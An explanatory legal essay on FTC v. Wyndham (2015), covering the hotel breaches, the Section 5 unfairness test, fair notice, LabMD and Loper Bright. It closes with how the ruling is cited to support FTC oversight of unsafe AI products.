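# FTC v. Wyndham (2015) as a legal basis for FTC oversight of AI

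## The hotel breaches and the ruling that weak security can be an unfair practice

Hackers broke into the Wyndham hotel group's computer systems three times and took payment card data from more than 619,000 customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, then sued the company. No rule set specific security requirements for hotel chains, and the FTC relied on a general ban on "unfair" business practices that dates from 1938. On 24 August 2015, the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit let the suit go ahead in *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide Corp.* (*Wyndham*). Commentators now cite the ruling to argue that the FTC can act against unsafe AI products without a new law.

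*CLE Materials for Confronting the Emerging Cyber Threat* (2016), a packet for a lawyers' training course, reprints Judge Ambro's opinion in full. The court sided with the FTC on both questions in the appeal: whether the agency has authority over weak data security, and whether the hotel company had fair notice of what the law forbade. The FTC had been bringing cases over lax data security since 2005, but nearly all of them settled, so judges had hardly examined its legal theory. *Wyndham and FTC Agree to Consent Order Ending Data Security Breach Litigation* (2015), a client note from Ropes & Gray, one of the firms that defended the hotel company, describes the suit as the first fully contested one of its kind.

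### Unfair practices and deceptive practices

Section 5(a) of the FTC Act, 15 U.S.C. § 45(a), outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce" and directs the FTC to prevent them, with exceptions for banks, airlines and a few other industries. Congress left the wording general on purpose. The original Act of 1914 covered only unfair methods of competition, and the Senate committee behind it considered listing the forbidden practices but decided against it, reasoning that even if the law named twenty, people could invent more. Congress added the ban on unfair or deceptive practices, which protects consumers, in 1938, after early court decisions had limited the 1914 wording to practices that harm competitors.

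"Unfair" and "deceptive" are separate grounds for a case. The FTC can show that a practice is unfair without showing that it deceived anyone, but it must weigh the practice's benefits against its harms. In a letter to Congress, the FTC (1983) defined a deceptive practice as a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. This test does not require the FTC to consider whether the deception had benefits. In the speech *The FTC's Use of Unfairness Authority*, J. Howard Beales (2003), then head of the agency's consumer protection bureau, called deception analysis a shortcut for this reason, since a material falsehood almost never has benefits worth weighing.

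A 1984 decision about tractors shows the difference between deception and unfairness. International Harvester had not told buyers about "fuel geysering", which could cause an explosion. The commissioners found no deception. Accidents were so rare (a rate below 0.001%) that the tractors were still fit for use, so the company's silence implied nothing false. But they found the silence unfair because the injuries were serious, a warning would have cost very little, and buyers had no other way to learn of the danger.

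### How the unfairness test took shape

The FTC first set out a test for unfairness in 1964, in a document explaining its rule on cigarette advertising and labels. The test had three factors: whether a practice offends established public policy; whether it is immoral, unethical, oppressive or unscrupulous; and whether it causes substantial injury to consumers, competitors or other businesses. The Supreme Court quoted these factors with apparent approval in 1972, in *FTC v. Sperry & Hutchinson*, and the FTC came to treat any one of them as enough to make a practice unfair.

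Beales says the agency then overreached. It tried to ban all advertising directed at children as immoral and contrary to public policy. It also proposed making sellers of non-prescription drugs advertise in the exact terms required on the label, without considering whether other truthful wording hurt anyone. Congress at one point withheld the FTC's funding, which shut the agency for several days, and then went fourteen years without reauthorising it. Beales was an official who favoured a narrow test, and his account reflects that. But the pressure from Congress was strong enough that the FTC set out its new policy in a letter to two senators whose subcommittee was about to hold hearings on the word "unfair".

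In that letter the FTC (1980) centred the test on consumer injury. An injury makes a practice unfair if it is substantial, if benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it, and if consumers could not reasonably have avoided it. Trivial or speculative harm does not count, and emotional harm ordinarily does not, but a small harm to many people can be substantial, as can a significant risk of concrete harm. The FTC also promised to weigh the burdens of any remedy, including paperwork and weaker incentives to innovate. It expected consumers to protect themselves by shopping around, and planned to intervene mainly where a seller's conduct obstructed that choice. The commissioners dropped the "unscrupulous" factor as a separate ground, noting that they had never relied on it alone, and kept public policy chiefly as evidence of injury.

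Congress wrote this test into Section 5 in 1994 as subsection (n). Under § 45(n), the FTC has no authority to call a practice unfair "unless" it "causes or is likely to cause" substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC may treat established public policy as evidence, but not as the primary basis for its finding. Both quoted phrases became important in *Wyndham*. "Likely to cause" allows the FTC to act before harm happens. "Unless" makes the listed conditions necessary, but they may not be sufficient.

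### The security failures and the three breaches

Wyndham licensed its brand to about 90 independently owned hotels. Each hotel had a property management system that held guests' names, home addresses, card numbers, expiry dates and security codes. Wyndham dictated how the hotels configured these systems, and it managed the systems and linked them to its network in Phoenix, Arizona. A weakness at one hotel could therefore expose guests at many others.

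The complaint alleges basic security weaknesses. Wyndham let hotels store card data in readable text. At one or more hotels, the user name and password for remote access to a system built by Micros Systems were both "micros". No firewall separated the hotels' systems from the corporate network and the internet. Wyndham knowingly let at least one hotel connect with an operating system that had not received a security update in more than three years. It did not keep an adequate inventory of the machines on its network, so it could not trace the source of at least one attack. It also did not limit outside vendors' access enough, and failed to watch for malware that hackers had already used against it.

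In April 2008 hackers broke into the local network of a hotel in Phoenix, then guessed user names and passwords until they reached an administrator account on Wyndham's network. They took unencrypted data on more than 500,000 accounts and sent it to a domain in Russia. In March 2009 they returned through another administrator account and took card data on about 50,000 customers of 39 hotels. According to the FTC, Wyndham did not notice for two months, until customers complained of fraudulent charges, and then found malware from the first attack on the systems of more than thirty hotels. A third intrusion in late 2009, again through an administrator account, exposed data on about 69,000 customers of 28 hotels. Wyndham learned of it in January 2010, after cardholders had complained to a credit card company.

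The FTC alleged at least $10.6 million in fraud. It also claimed that customers paid some unreimbursed charges, lost access to credit, and spent time and money dealing with the fraud.

Throughout this period, the hotel company's website carried a privacy policy promising "industry standard practices", 128-bit encryption and firewalls. The FTC therefore sued the company, alleging that the policy was deceptive and the security itself was unfair. The FTC (2012) announced the suit in June 2012. The case began in Arizona and moved at the company's request to New Jersey, where Judge Esther Salas refused to dismiss either claim. She allowed the company to appeal the unfairness ruling before trial, but the deception claim never went before the Third Circuit.

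### The challenge to the FTC's authority

In Wyndham Hotels & Resorts' *Appellant's Opening Brief and Joint Appendix Vol. 1* (2014), the company's lawyers described it as a crime victim that the government had chosen to sue instead of help. The FTC Act, they wrote, "is not a federal cybersecurity statute". Their first group of arguments relied on the ordinary meaning of "unfair". They argued that even a practice that meets every condition in § 45(n) is lawful unless it is also unfair in that ordinary sense. The court allowed that § 45(n) might not be a complete list of the requirements for unfairness, but it found each extra requirement Wyndham proposed either wrong or satisfied.

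One requirement Wyndham proposed was that unfair conduct must be unscrupulous or unethical. It relied on a 1934 Supreme Court case, *FTC v. R.F. Keppel & Brother*, but Judge Ambro found no such rule there and noted that the Supreme Court had rejected the same reading of the 1964 factors in *Sperry & Hutchinson*. The FTC's own 1980 letter also supports his view. Such a requirement would matter a good deal in practice, because a company can be careless with customers' data without any bad motive, and Wyndham's brief stressed that it had gained nothing from the hackers' crimes.

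Wyndham also cited a dictionary definition of "unfair" as inequitable or marked by injustice. The court saw no need to decide whether conduct must meet that definition, because the alleged conduct did. It reasoned that a company does not act equitably if it attracts privacy-minded customers with a promise, spends too little to keep it, exposes them to financial injury and keeps the profits. That reasoning relies on the privacy policy, which was also the basis of the deception claim, and the court acknowledged that it could not completely separate the two theories.

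Wyndham's most intuitive argument was that a business cannot treat its customers unfairly when criminals have victimised the business itself. The court could think of no authority for this. Section 45(n) covers practices "likely" to cause injury, so a practice can be unfair before any criminal has acted. The court also borrowed from negligence law, under which a defendant is liable for harm that someone else directly inflicts if the risk of that person's act is what made the defendant's conduct careless. The harm must be foreseeable, but Wyndham had not claimed that the breaches were unforeseeable, and Judge Ambro thought such a claim would be especially implausible for the second and third.

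Wyndham also argued that if weak passwords are unfair, the FTC could regulate the locks on hotel room doors, require every shop to post armed guards and sue supermarkets that are slow to sweep up banana peels. The court called this "alarmist to say the least" and replied that a supermarket would hardly deserve immunity if it left out so many peels that 619,000 customers fell. That is only half an answer, because it gives no rule for a shop where three customers fall. Any limit has to come from § 45(n), under which the FTC must show substantial injury and must lose if the precautions would cost consumers more than they save.

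Wyndham's second group of arguments concerned what Congress had done since 1938. Between 1998 and 2003, Congress passed three laws on particular kinds of data: the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act on financial institutions, and an amendment to the Fair Credit Reporting Act on the disposal of consumer records. Wyndham argued that Congress would have had no reason to pass these laws if the FTC could already police data security under Section 5. It cited *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), in which the Supreme Court held that later tobacco laws had barred the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from regulating tobacco.

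The court thought the tobacco case far stronger. The FDA had disclaimed power over tobacco for decades while Congress passed six tobacco statutes. Had the FDA's authority applied, the agency would have had to ban the product, which contradicted Congress's choice to regulate it. Nothing in the privacy laws contradicted a reading of Section 5 that takes in data security. Each of them also did something that Section 5 does not:

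| Later law | What it added to the FTC's existing power |
|---|---|
| Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (1998) | Required the FTC to write rules, and let it use a quicker procedure than the one it must usually follow |
| Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (1999) | Required security standards for financial institutions, with a lighter burden than § 45(n) |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act amendment (2003) | Required disposal rules, within an Act that gives the FTC wider reach over who must comply |

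Wyndham also argued that the FTC had repeatedly asked Congress for the power it now claimed to have. The court examined the four statements Wyndham cited. In two, both from 2011, FTC officials had told Congress that failing to take reasonable security measures could already be an unfair practice. In the other two, from 1998 and 2000, the FTC conceded only that it could not make companies adopt "fair information practice policies", which would have required them to tell consumers what data they collect, give them a say in its use and let them correct errors. Such policies would apply even to companies that collect data without injuring anyone, so the FTC could lack the power to require them and still have power over a breach that costs customers money.

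The court's answer on later statutes is the most careful of these, because the court checked what each law added. That answer works only when the later laws are compatible with Section 5. A statute that conflicted with the FTC's reading would make the tobacco case relevant again.

### Harm weighed against the cost of better security

How weak does security have to be before it is unfair? Judge Ambro read § 45(n) as calling for a cost-benefit analysis. On one side are the probability and expected size of the harms that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, at a given level of security. On the other are the costs that would fall on consumers if the company invested in something stronger. The opinion contains no formula, but the idea translates into one easily. Let *p* be the yearly chance of a breach under present security, *q* the lower chance under better security, *H* the unavoidable harm a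 breach would do to consumers, and *C* the yearly cost to consumers of the improvement. Leaving the improvement out fails the test when

(*p* − *q*) × *H* > *C*

A hypothetical hotel chain stores 200,000 card numbers in readable text. A breach would cost each cardholder an average of $50 in losses they cannot avoid, so *H* is $10 million. Encryption and a sensible password policy would cut the chance of a breach from 10% to 2% a year and add $300,000 a year to guests' bills. These measures would prevent 8% of $10 million, or $800,000 of expected harm a year, for $300,000, so going without them fails the test. Once they are in place, round-the-clock monitoring would cut the chance from 2% to 1% at a cost of $500,000. That would prevent only $100,000 of expected harm, so the chain can decline it without acting unfairly.

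The answer depends heavily on the inputs. If guests could easily have avoided $40 of each $50 loss, *H* falls to $2 million, encryption prevents only $160,000 of expected harm, and even storing card numbers in readable text passes the test. Real figures for *p* and *q* are hard to find, and the two sides in a lawsuit will estimate them differently. The court accepted that there would be borderline cases but did not think this was one, because the FTC alleged that Wyndham had no firewalls at critical points in its network and no encryption for certain customer files, not that these protections were too weak.

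### Questions the court left open

The court in *Wyndham* decided less about unfairness than the case's reputation suggests. The hotel company had asked for dismissal before trial, when a court takes the plaintiff's factual claims as true and asks only whether they could amount to a violation. No judge or jury had tested whether the password was "micros" or whether the fraud came to $10.6 million. After rejecting the company's arguments on authority, the court assumed for the rest of the opinion that the conduct was unfair. It expressly left open whether the practices failed the cost-benefit analysis, since neither side had briefed the point.

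The Third Circuit also declined to decide whether the FTC had properly pleaded a substantial and unavoidable injury, because it had not accepted that question for appeal. The Wyndham Hotels & Resorts brief devoted a section to arguing that the FTC had not. It cited the "zero liability" pages of card networks such as Visa and MasterCard, presumably to show that cardholders could get fraudulent charges reversed. The argument was not frivolous. If banks refund nearly everything, the remaining injury is mostly lost time and inconvenience, though for a very large number of people.

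Whether § 45(n) lists everything the FTC must prove also remains open. The court repeated in its conclusion that the three conditions "may be necessary rather than sufficient". A future defendant can argue for a further requirement, other than those Wyndham proposed unsuccessfully.

The last gap concerns whether guests could have avoided the harm. The FTC argued that they could not protect themselves by booking elsewhere because Wyndham's privacy policy misled them about its security. Wyndham never contested this, and the court found it plausible that the policy was at least part of the reason guests could not avoid the harm. In a footnote, Ambro acknowledged the argument that consumers cannot judge a merchant's data security even without a misleading policy, but he did not decide it because the parties had not raised it. *Wyndham* is therefore a stronger precedent against a company that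 has made a reassuring promise about security than against one that has said nothing.

### The 2015 settlement

None of these questions reached trial. The parties filed a settlement on 9 December 2015, three and a half months after the ruling, and the district court entered it two days later. The *Stipulated Order for Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey, 2015) required no payment. Wyndham did not admit breaking the law, and each side paid its own legal costs.

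Wyndham accepted supervision for up to twenty years. It had to run a written security programme for card data, covering staff training, risk assessment, testing and the choice of outside vendors. Every year an independent assessor had to measure its systems against the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, which the card industry maintains. The assessor also had to certify whether the company treated each franchised hotel's network as untrusted, which closes the route the hackers took in 2008. After any breach involving more than 10,000 card numbers, the company had to obtain a forensic report within 180 days and give it to the FTC within ten days of receiving it.

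If Wyndham passed an annual assessment, it counted as complying with the security programme for up to a year, unless it had misled the assessor. The order therefore gave the company the detailed written standard it had complained of lacking, which the card industry had drafted. The order covers only card data, meaning the full card number and any cardholder name, expiry date or service code stored with it. It does not cover the home addresses and telephone numbers that the hotels also held.

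When the FTC (2015) announced the settlement, its chairwoman, Edith Ramirez, said the court rulings had "affirmed the vital role the FTC plays" in data security. The rulings affirmed the FTC's authority to bring the case, but Wyndham settled before any court decided whether its security had been unfair.

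## How much warning the law must give a company

Wyndham also argued that, even if the FTC has authority over weak data security, the agency had never told businesses which measures Section 5 requires. The company relied on fair notice, a doctrine that courts derive from the Constitution's guarantee of due process. A law fails the doctrine if a person of ordinary intelligence cannot tell what it forbids, or if it is so vague that officials can enforce it against whomever they like. Wyndham raised arbitrary enforcement in only a few sentences of a reply brief, so the judges considered only whether the company had enough warning.

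### Why deference calls for more warning

How much warning a law must give depends on the kind of law. In the Third Circuit's *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), Judge Ambro started with criminal law, where a court may not convict someone on an "unexpected and indefensible" reading of a statute. Civil laws can be less precise because the consequences are milder. Civil laws that regulate business can be vaguer still, and fail only when they amount to "no rule or standard at all".

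Sometimes, though, an agency and not a court has the main say over what a law means. Ambro described three settings:

| Setting | Whose reading prevails | Warning the company must have |
|---|---|---|
| A court reads a statute itself | The court's; the agency's view counts only as far as it persuades | The ordinary, low standard for civil laws |
| A court defers to an agency's reading of a statute | The agency's, if reasonable | "Ascertainable certainty" of what the law requires |
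| A court defers to an agency's reading of its own regulation | The agency's, if reasonable | "Ascertainable certainty" of the agency's reading |

Ascertainable certainty is much more demanding. The company must be able to work out in advance what conduct the agency requires, not just see that it might be liable.

Ambro gave two reasons for the difference. First, a court normally looks for the best reading of an unclear law, but an agency that receives deference can choose any reasonable one, including one stricter than the best. Suppose a statute requires "adequate" ventilation in factories, and the best reading is four changes of air an hour. If six is also a reasonable reading, an agency with deference could insist on six, and a factory owner who had worked out the best reading and provided four would still be liable. Second, courts are easier to predict. Lawyers can apply the same methods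 of interpretation that judges use and make a fair guess at the result, whereas agencies also draw on technical expertise and on political priorities that can change with the president.

### How the hotel company lost the stricter standard

Wyndham argued that it was entitled to "ascertainable certainty" about which specific security practices the law required. But Judge Ambro counted seven times that Wyndham had also argued that no FTC interpretation of Section 5 deserved deference.

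Wyndham had an obvious motive to argue against deference, since deference would have helped the FTC on the question of authority. In January 2014, in a separate case against the medical laboratory LabMD, the commissioners had ruled that Section 5 covers data security. Wyndham dismissed that ruling as self-serving, later objected that it was not final, and finally argued that the question was too important economically and politically for deference. When the judges asked at the hearing whether the FTC had decided that security practices can be unfair, Wyndham's lawyer said no. He or she said that neither the settlements nor the FTC's 2007 brochure counted as such a decision, and agreed that the FTC was asking the court to interpret the law in the first instance.

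The judges accepted Wyndham's position that no FTC reading of the statute bound them. They were therefore simply interpreting a civil statute, and the company was entitled to notice of what the statute means rather than of how the FTC interprets it. The precedents Wyndham cited for the stricter standard did not help, because in all of them a court was either reviewing an agency's decision or considering whether to defer to one.

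This part of *Wyndham* therefore depends on how one defendant argued its case. The court said it would reconsider how much notice the company should have had if deference to the FTC became appropriate later in the lawsuit. A company appealing a formal FTC decision, rather than defending a suit in court, would have a better claim to the stricter notice standard.

### What counted as warning

Under the lower standard, the court asked whether the company could reasonably foresee that a court might find that the statute covered its conduct. Ambro conceded that § 45(n) is "far from precise", but thought companies could learn from it that they face a cost-benefit test. Due process does not require a law to eliminate close cases. He quoted a 1913 Supreme Court opinion in a criminal antitrust case, according to which a person's fate under the law often depends on "estimating rightly" some matter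 of degree.

Wyndham had made the question easier. As the judges read its briefs, it did not claim to have lacked warning that poor data security can, in general, be an unfair practice. It complained only that it had no notice of which specific measures it needed. It also did not argue that its own practices passed the cost-benefit test, apart from one sentence in a reply brief saying that its view of unreasonable security might differ from the FTC's. Judge Ambro dismissed that sentence as "too little and too late".

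He also judged the challenge on the FTC's allegation that some protections were missing altogether. Besides the gaps in firewalls and encryption, the FTC alleged that the company did not restrict which internet addresses could connect and never required some users to change the default password. A company whose firewall proved too weak could make a much better argument.

The repeated breaches were the strongest evidence that Wyndham had adequate warning. Ambro wrote that after the second attack, it should have been "painfully clear" that a court could find the company's conduct failed the test. That argument is hard to rebut, but it applies only to what Wyndham did after the second attack. The first attack exposed most of the card data, so the FTC needs another source of warning for the conduct that preceded it.

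One source of warning was a guidebook, *Protecting Personal Information: A Guide for Business*, which the FTC published in 2007, the year before the first attack. The FTC advised businesses to consider encrypting sensitive data stored on a network, to install software makers' security patches, to use firewalls and to require strong passwords. It warned that hackers try default passwords first, and recommended a plan for investigating breaches and fixing the weaknesses that allowed them. The guidebook did not present any of this as a legal requirement, and Ambro agreed that it could not provide ascertainable certainty by itself. He thought it could still have helped the company see that its conduct might fail the test.

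The FTC had also issued four or five complaints against other companies over unfair data security before April 2008. (The count is uncertain because the one against the retailer TJX bears a date in July 2008.) The court compared the hotel company's case with a 2006 complaint against CardSystems Solutions, a card payment processor, and found that every allegation in it had a close counterpart. Three of the five pairs show how close they were:

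| FTC's allegation against CardSystems | FTC's allegation against the hotel company |
|---|---|
| Stored personal information in a vulnerable format for up to 30 days | Let hotels store card data in readable text |
| Did not use strong passwords to keep hackers from taking control of its computers | Did not require passwords that are hard to guess, and allowed default ones for remote access |
| Did not use readily available measures to limit access between its computers and from the internet | Did not use readily available measures, such as firewalls, to limit access between the hotels, its own network and the internet |

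The commissioners must vote before the FTC issues a complaint, so each complaint shows that they believed certain practices failed the § 45(n) test. Wyndham objected that the complaints listed failures that "taken together" broke the law, without identifying which ones mattered. Ambro replied that such a list can still alert a company to possible liability, and that every failure listed in the CardSystems complaint matched one alleged against Wyndham.

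Three of the court's footnotes qualify this reasoning considerably. In footnote 22, the court agreed that consent orders were "of little use" for understanding what Section 5 requires, because companies that sign them admit nothing and the terms mostly concern future conduct. The court therefore counted only the FTC's complaints as warning.

In footnote 23, the court doubted whether it was fair to expect companies in 2008 to read FTC complaints. When the judges asked how companies would have known to do so, the FTC's lawyer said that a careful general counsel follows the agency's work. The lawyer could not give an example of the FTC telling the public to look to complaints for guidance. These doubts did not help Wyndham, because it never claimed to have been unaware of the complaints, but they might help a small business without a legal department.

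In footnote 20, the court wrote that civil laws with penalties close to criminal ones may have to meet the stricter notice test for criminal laws. It did not know what remedy the trial judge might impose, and Wyndham had not said. A defendant facing very large fines could cite the footnote to demand more notice.

### Settlements, reasonableness and negligence

Business groups denied that documents like these can give notice of the law. Andrews and Samp (2014), in *Brief of Washington Legal Foundation and Allied Educational Foundation as Amici Curiae*, called the FTC's approach "catch-as-catch-can" and argued that settlements with other companies and an online brochure are no substitute for rules. They pointed out that these documents did not come out of formal adjudication and contain no reasoned analysis of the statute, and that the public has no chance to comment when an agency makes law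 this way.

Their brief had the same weakness as Wyndham's case. They argued in the first half that the FTC's reading deserved no deference, and in the second that the FTC had failed to give fair notice. Under the Third Circuit's reasoning, if a court accepts the first argument, the company can demand less notice.

The main reply is that the law often works through general standards which courts apply case by case. In negligence law, for example, courts hold drivers and surgeons liable for failing to take reasonable care, though no statute lists everything that care requires. The Supreme Court has also accepted that an agency may develop its standards in individual cases where a general rule would be of little use, and Wyndham did not dispute that agencies may choose between rules and cases. In the district court, Judge Salas had relied on the "flexibility necessarily inherent in Section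 5".

This answers the complaint about reasonableness better than the complaint about settlements. Negligence law has developed through judgments that explain why one defendant was careless and another was not. Because the FTC's cases nearly always settled, companies could read the agency's allegations but rarely a judge's assessment of them.

### *LabMD* and orders to be "reasonable"

LabMD, a laboratory that tested samples for cancer, fought its case to the end, and the FTC suffered a serious defeat. Around 2005, someone installed the file-sharing program LimeWire on the billing manager's computer, against company policy. This exposed a 1,718-page file with the names, birth dates, Social Security numbers and laboratory test codes of 9,300 people. A security company, Tiversa, downloaded the file in 2008 and tried to sell LabMD its services, falsely claiming that the file was spreading across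 file-sharing networks. LabMD refused, and in 2009 Tiversa arranged for the FTC to receive the file.

The FTC began an in-house case against LabMD in 2013. Its administrative judge dismissed the complaint because the agency had not proved that LabMD's security had caused, or was likely to cause, substantial injury. In 2016 the commissioners reversed that decision, holding that the disclosure itself had harmed people's privacy and that exposing the file was likely to injure them. They ordered LabMD, which had by then stopped operating, to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme and maintain it for at least twenty years.

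In *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit threw out that order. The court assumed, without deciding, that LabMD's negligent security was an unfair practice, and ruled only on whether a court could enforce the order. Judge Tjoflat tested this with an imaginary hearing. The FTC claims that LabMD's programme is unreasonable because it lacks some measure, *x*. LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable programme does not need *x*, and an equally qualified expert for the FTC disagrees. The judge cannot tell from the order which expert is right, so the FTC cannot prove a violation by "clear and convincing" evidence, the standard for holding a company in contempt. If the judge orders *x* anyway, the FTC can come back for *y* and then *z*, until the court is in effect running the company.

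Vagueness was a more serious problem because the penalty for breaking an FTC order was at the time up to $41,484 for each violation, or for each day of a continuing one. Tjoflat warned that penalties under an imprecise order may themselves violate due process. A narrow order could have survived. He suggested that if the FTC had complained only about LimeWire, it could have ordered LabMD to make it impossible for employees to install unauthorised programs.

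The Washington Legal Foundation (2018), one of the two groups behind the 2014 brief, took the ruling to mean that "reasonableness" was too vague for the FTC ever to prove a practice unreasonable by clear and convincing evidence. That is a fair account of proceedings to enforce an order, where contempt requires this heightened burden of proof. But Tjoflat did not apply that burden to the earlier question of whether a company has broken Section 5.

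*LabMD* and *Wyndham* are compatible, at least on notice. In *Wyndham*, the Third Circuit asked whether a company could foresee liability under the statute. *LabMD* concerned an FTC order, and the Eleventh Circuit asked whether a company subject to it could tell what it had to do. A general standard can be clear enough to show that a company with no firewall risks liability, yet too vague to use in an order enforced by daily fines. Wyndham's settlement largely avoided this problem by tying the company's duties to the card industry's written standard.

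The two courts disagree more about where a standard of unfairness comes from. Tjoflat wrote that substantial injury to consumers is not enough, and that the practice must also violate a "clear and well-established" policy found in the Constitution, a statute or the judge-made common law. The commissioners had not named a source, so he supplied the common law of negligence. He based the policy requirement on the FTC's 1980 letter to Congress, but the Third Circuit's opinion, reprinted in *CLE Materials for Confronting the Emerging Cyber Threat*, quotes the same letter for the view that unjustified consumer injury can be sufficient "by itself". The requirement is also in tension with the limit on public policy in § 45(n), which Tjoflat found ambiguous.

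The Third Circuit's reading of the letter is better, and Tjoflat arguably did not need his requirement to decide a case about the wording of an order. But *Wyndham* left room for additional conditions of this kind. The requirement changes little for careless security, where negligence law is an easy source to name, but it could matter a good deal for a harmful practice with no counterpart in existing law.

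### After the end of *Chevron* deference

When the Third Circuit decided *Wyndham*, courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984). The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. Hogan Lovells' client note *Supreme Court overturns Chevron* points out that judges may still take guidance from an agency's experience and must respect a decision by Congress to leave a matter to the agency.

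The effect on fair notice must be inferred from *Wyndham* and *Loper Bright* together. The notice standard stays the same when a court reads a statute itself, which is now the normal situation. The notice ruling in *Wyndham* should survive intact because the court gave the FTC no deference. Shortly before *Loper Bright*, Campbell and Gray's *The Role of Chevron Deference in Federal Privacy Regulation* (2024) concluded that *Chevron* played no key role in FTC enforcement, and used *Wyndham* as an example. The FTC also had less deference to lose than most agencies. According to American Action Forum's *Loper Bright and the FTC*, courts applied *Chevron* in only 36.4% of cases about the FTC's readings of statutes, compared with 81.3% for the Surface Transportation Board.

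*Loper Bright* ended judicial deference to agencies' readings of statutes, which removed most of the basis for requiring ascertainable certainty in those cases. An agency can no longer impose a stricter reading than the best one just because the wording is unclear, so a company can predict its duties by reading the statute as a judge would. Deference to an agency's reading of its own regulations rests on a different precedent, *Auer v. Robbins* (1997), so the ascertainable certainty standard should still apply there. It would help a defendant like Wyndham only if the FTC wrote a regulation and then relied on its own interpretation of it.

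*Loper Bright* probably makes it easier for the FTC to show fair notice and harder to establish its authority. A defendant has less basis for demanding ascertainable certainty but, as White (2024) explains in *Stay Inside the Lines*, the FTC must now persuade judges that its reading of the law is the best one, not merely a reasonable one.

Some lawyers think the FTC keeps more power than that. Public Citizen's *How much deference must courts give federal consumer protection agency determinations* (2024), a blog post from the day after *Loper Bright*, argues that the word "unfair" leaves the decision to the FTC. (Public Citizen had supported the agency in *Wyndham*.) In *Loper Bright*, the justices mentioned "appropriate" and "reasonable" as words that give agencies flexibility, and Congress left "unfair" undefined on purpose. On this view, a court should uphold the FTC's decision if the conditions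 in § 45(n) are met and the decision is not arbitrary.

The argument has some support. In *LabMD*, the Eleventh Circuit acknowledged that courts owe "some deference" to the FTC's judgment that a practice is unfair, and it cited a 1986 Supreme Court case rather than *Chevron*. The Congressional Research Service (2024) expects that courts may now be more willing to find that statutes delegate authority to agencies, and Keane (2026) cites the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule for the view that this delegation can be implied. But unlike Section 5, the law behind one of the justices' examples expressly referred to the judgment of the agency's head. The argument also applies better to a case like *LabMD*, where the commissioners had ruled, than to one like *Wyndham*, where the FTC was only a plaintiff.

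If courts accept that the word "unfair" lets the FTC choose among several reasonable readings, the FTC may have to give companies more warning. Ambro's reasons for requiring more warning apply to any agency with that choice, whether it comes from *Chevron* or from the statute's wording. A defendant could then demand ascertainable certainty, the standard that Wyndham's own arguments ruled out in its case.

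## How the ruling is used to argue for FTC power over AI products

The argument that the FTC can already act against unsafe AI products has four steps:

1. Section 5 names no technology. Congress kept the wording general so that it would cover practices people had not yet invented.
2. *Wyndham* confirmed that the FTC can apply Section 5 to the careless handling of a new technology without first writing a rule.
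3. A company can be liable for foreseeable harm that someone else inflicts, as the hotel company could be for the hackers' fraud.
4. A company that releases an AI product without reasonable safeguards can therefore commit an unfair practice, even if a criminal user does the damage.

The first step is hard to dispute. The next two are good law in the Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands. Federal judges elsewhere, including in California, where several of the largest AI developers are based, are free to disagree with *Wyndham*. The fourth step needs more support than the others because the FTC would have to show that releasing a particular product without a particular safeguard meets every condition in § 45(n). The Third Circuit did not decide that question even for the hotels.

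### Arguments from the ruling and from the enforcement programme

Some advocates of FTC power over AI products rely on *Wyndham* itself, while others rely on the FTC's many data security cases, nearly all of which ended in settlements. The ruling has more legal weight, because a settlement shows only what the FTC alleged and what one company agreed to do.

Before the Third Circuit ruled, law professor Dennis Hirsch relied on the case in *Unfair! Or Is It?* (2014), an opinion piece about the use of big data to make predictions about people. He described a profile that picks out people likely to develop diabetes. A clinic could use it to offer preventive care, but a lender could use it to refuse loans to people who may never fall ill. Hirsch thought the § 45(n) test could separate the good uses from the bad, and that the logic of Judge Salas's district court decision "may well extend" to unfair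 profiling.

Hirsch (2015), in *That's Unfair! Or is it?*, proposed that the FTC use existing laws on discrimination, credit reporting and genetic information as evidence of which uses of data are harmful. He overstates the statute when he writes that the FTC must rely on established policies, because § 45(n) only permits it to consider them. His list could still be useful, because a court that follows *LabMD* will ask which established policy a practice violates, and the FTC could easily name a discrimination statute.

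Hirsch also expected the FTC's cases to form a body of precedent that would guide companies. But nearly all of them end in consent orders, which the Third Circuit gave little weight as guidance.

*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024), a memo from the think tank Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), makes the fullest use of the Third Circuit's opinion. It cites the opinion for the unfairness test, for the point that conduct can be unfair before anyone is injured, and for liability when a third party does the harm. The memo suggests that the FTC could follow the model of its data security cases by suing AI developers that ignore safety practices and settling on terms that include outside audits and the deletion of models. LawAI argues that if courts accepted the theory, the result would be "something resembling a licensing regime", built case by case, though only as a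 stopgap.

LawAI's point about third parties combines two legal theories. The first is the reasoning in *Wyndham* about foreseeable crime, which concerns unfairness. The second is that a company may not supply others with the "means and instrumentalities" of deception. LawAI supports the second theory with the FTC's 2019 complaint against Devumi, a seller of automated social media accounts. A complaint contains only allegations, so the *Wyndham* theory has better support.

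Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) are more cautious in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, a report on attacks against AI systems that summarises a workshop held by Georgetown and Stanford research centres in July 2022. They knew of no case in which the FTC had treated the release of a vulnerable AI system as a violation, but thought one was "easy to imagine", especially where the weakness is common to all machine learning models and the company could have anticipated it. They cite *Wyndham* and *LabMD* together, and describe the FTC's authority over data security as uncertain even without AI.

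Two other works rely on the FTC's data-security enforcement programme. One is *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), by Raji and colleagues, which is about AI products that do not work. They noted that the FTC had sued companies for failing to protect data against unknown attackers, and inferred that it could also act on foreseeable, harmful failures of AI products after release, even if outsiders were partly to blame. They do not discuss *Wyndham* by name. They argue more broadly that broken AI resembles other product failures, which regulators already know how to handle.

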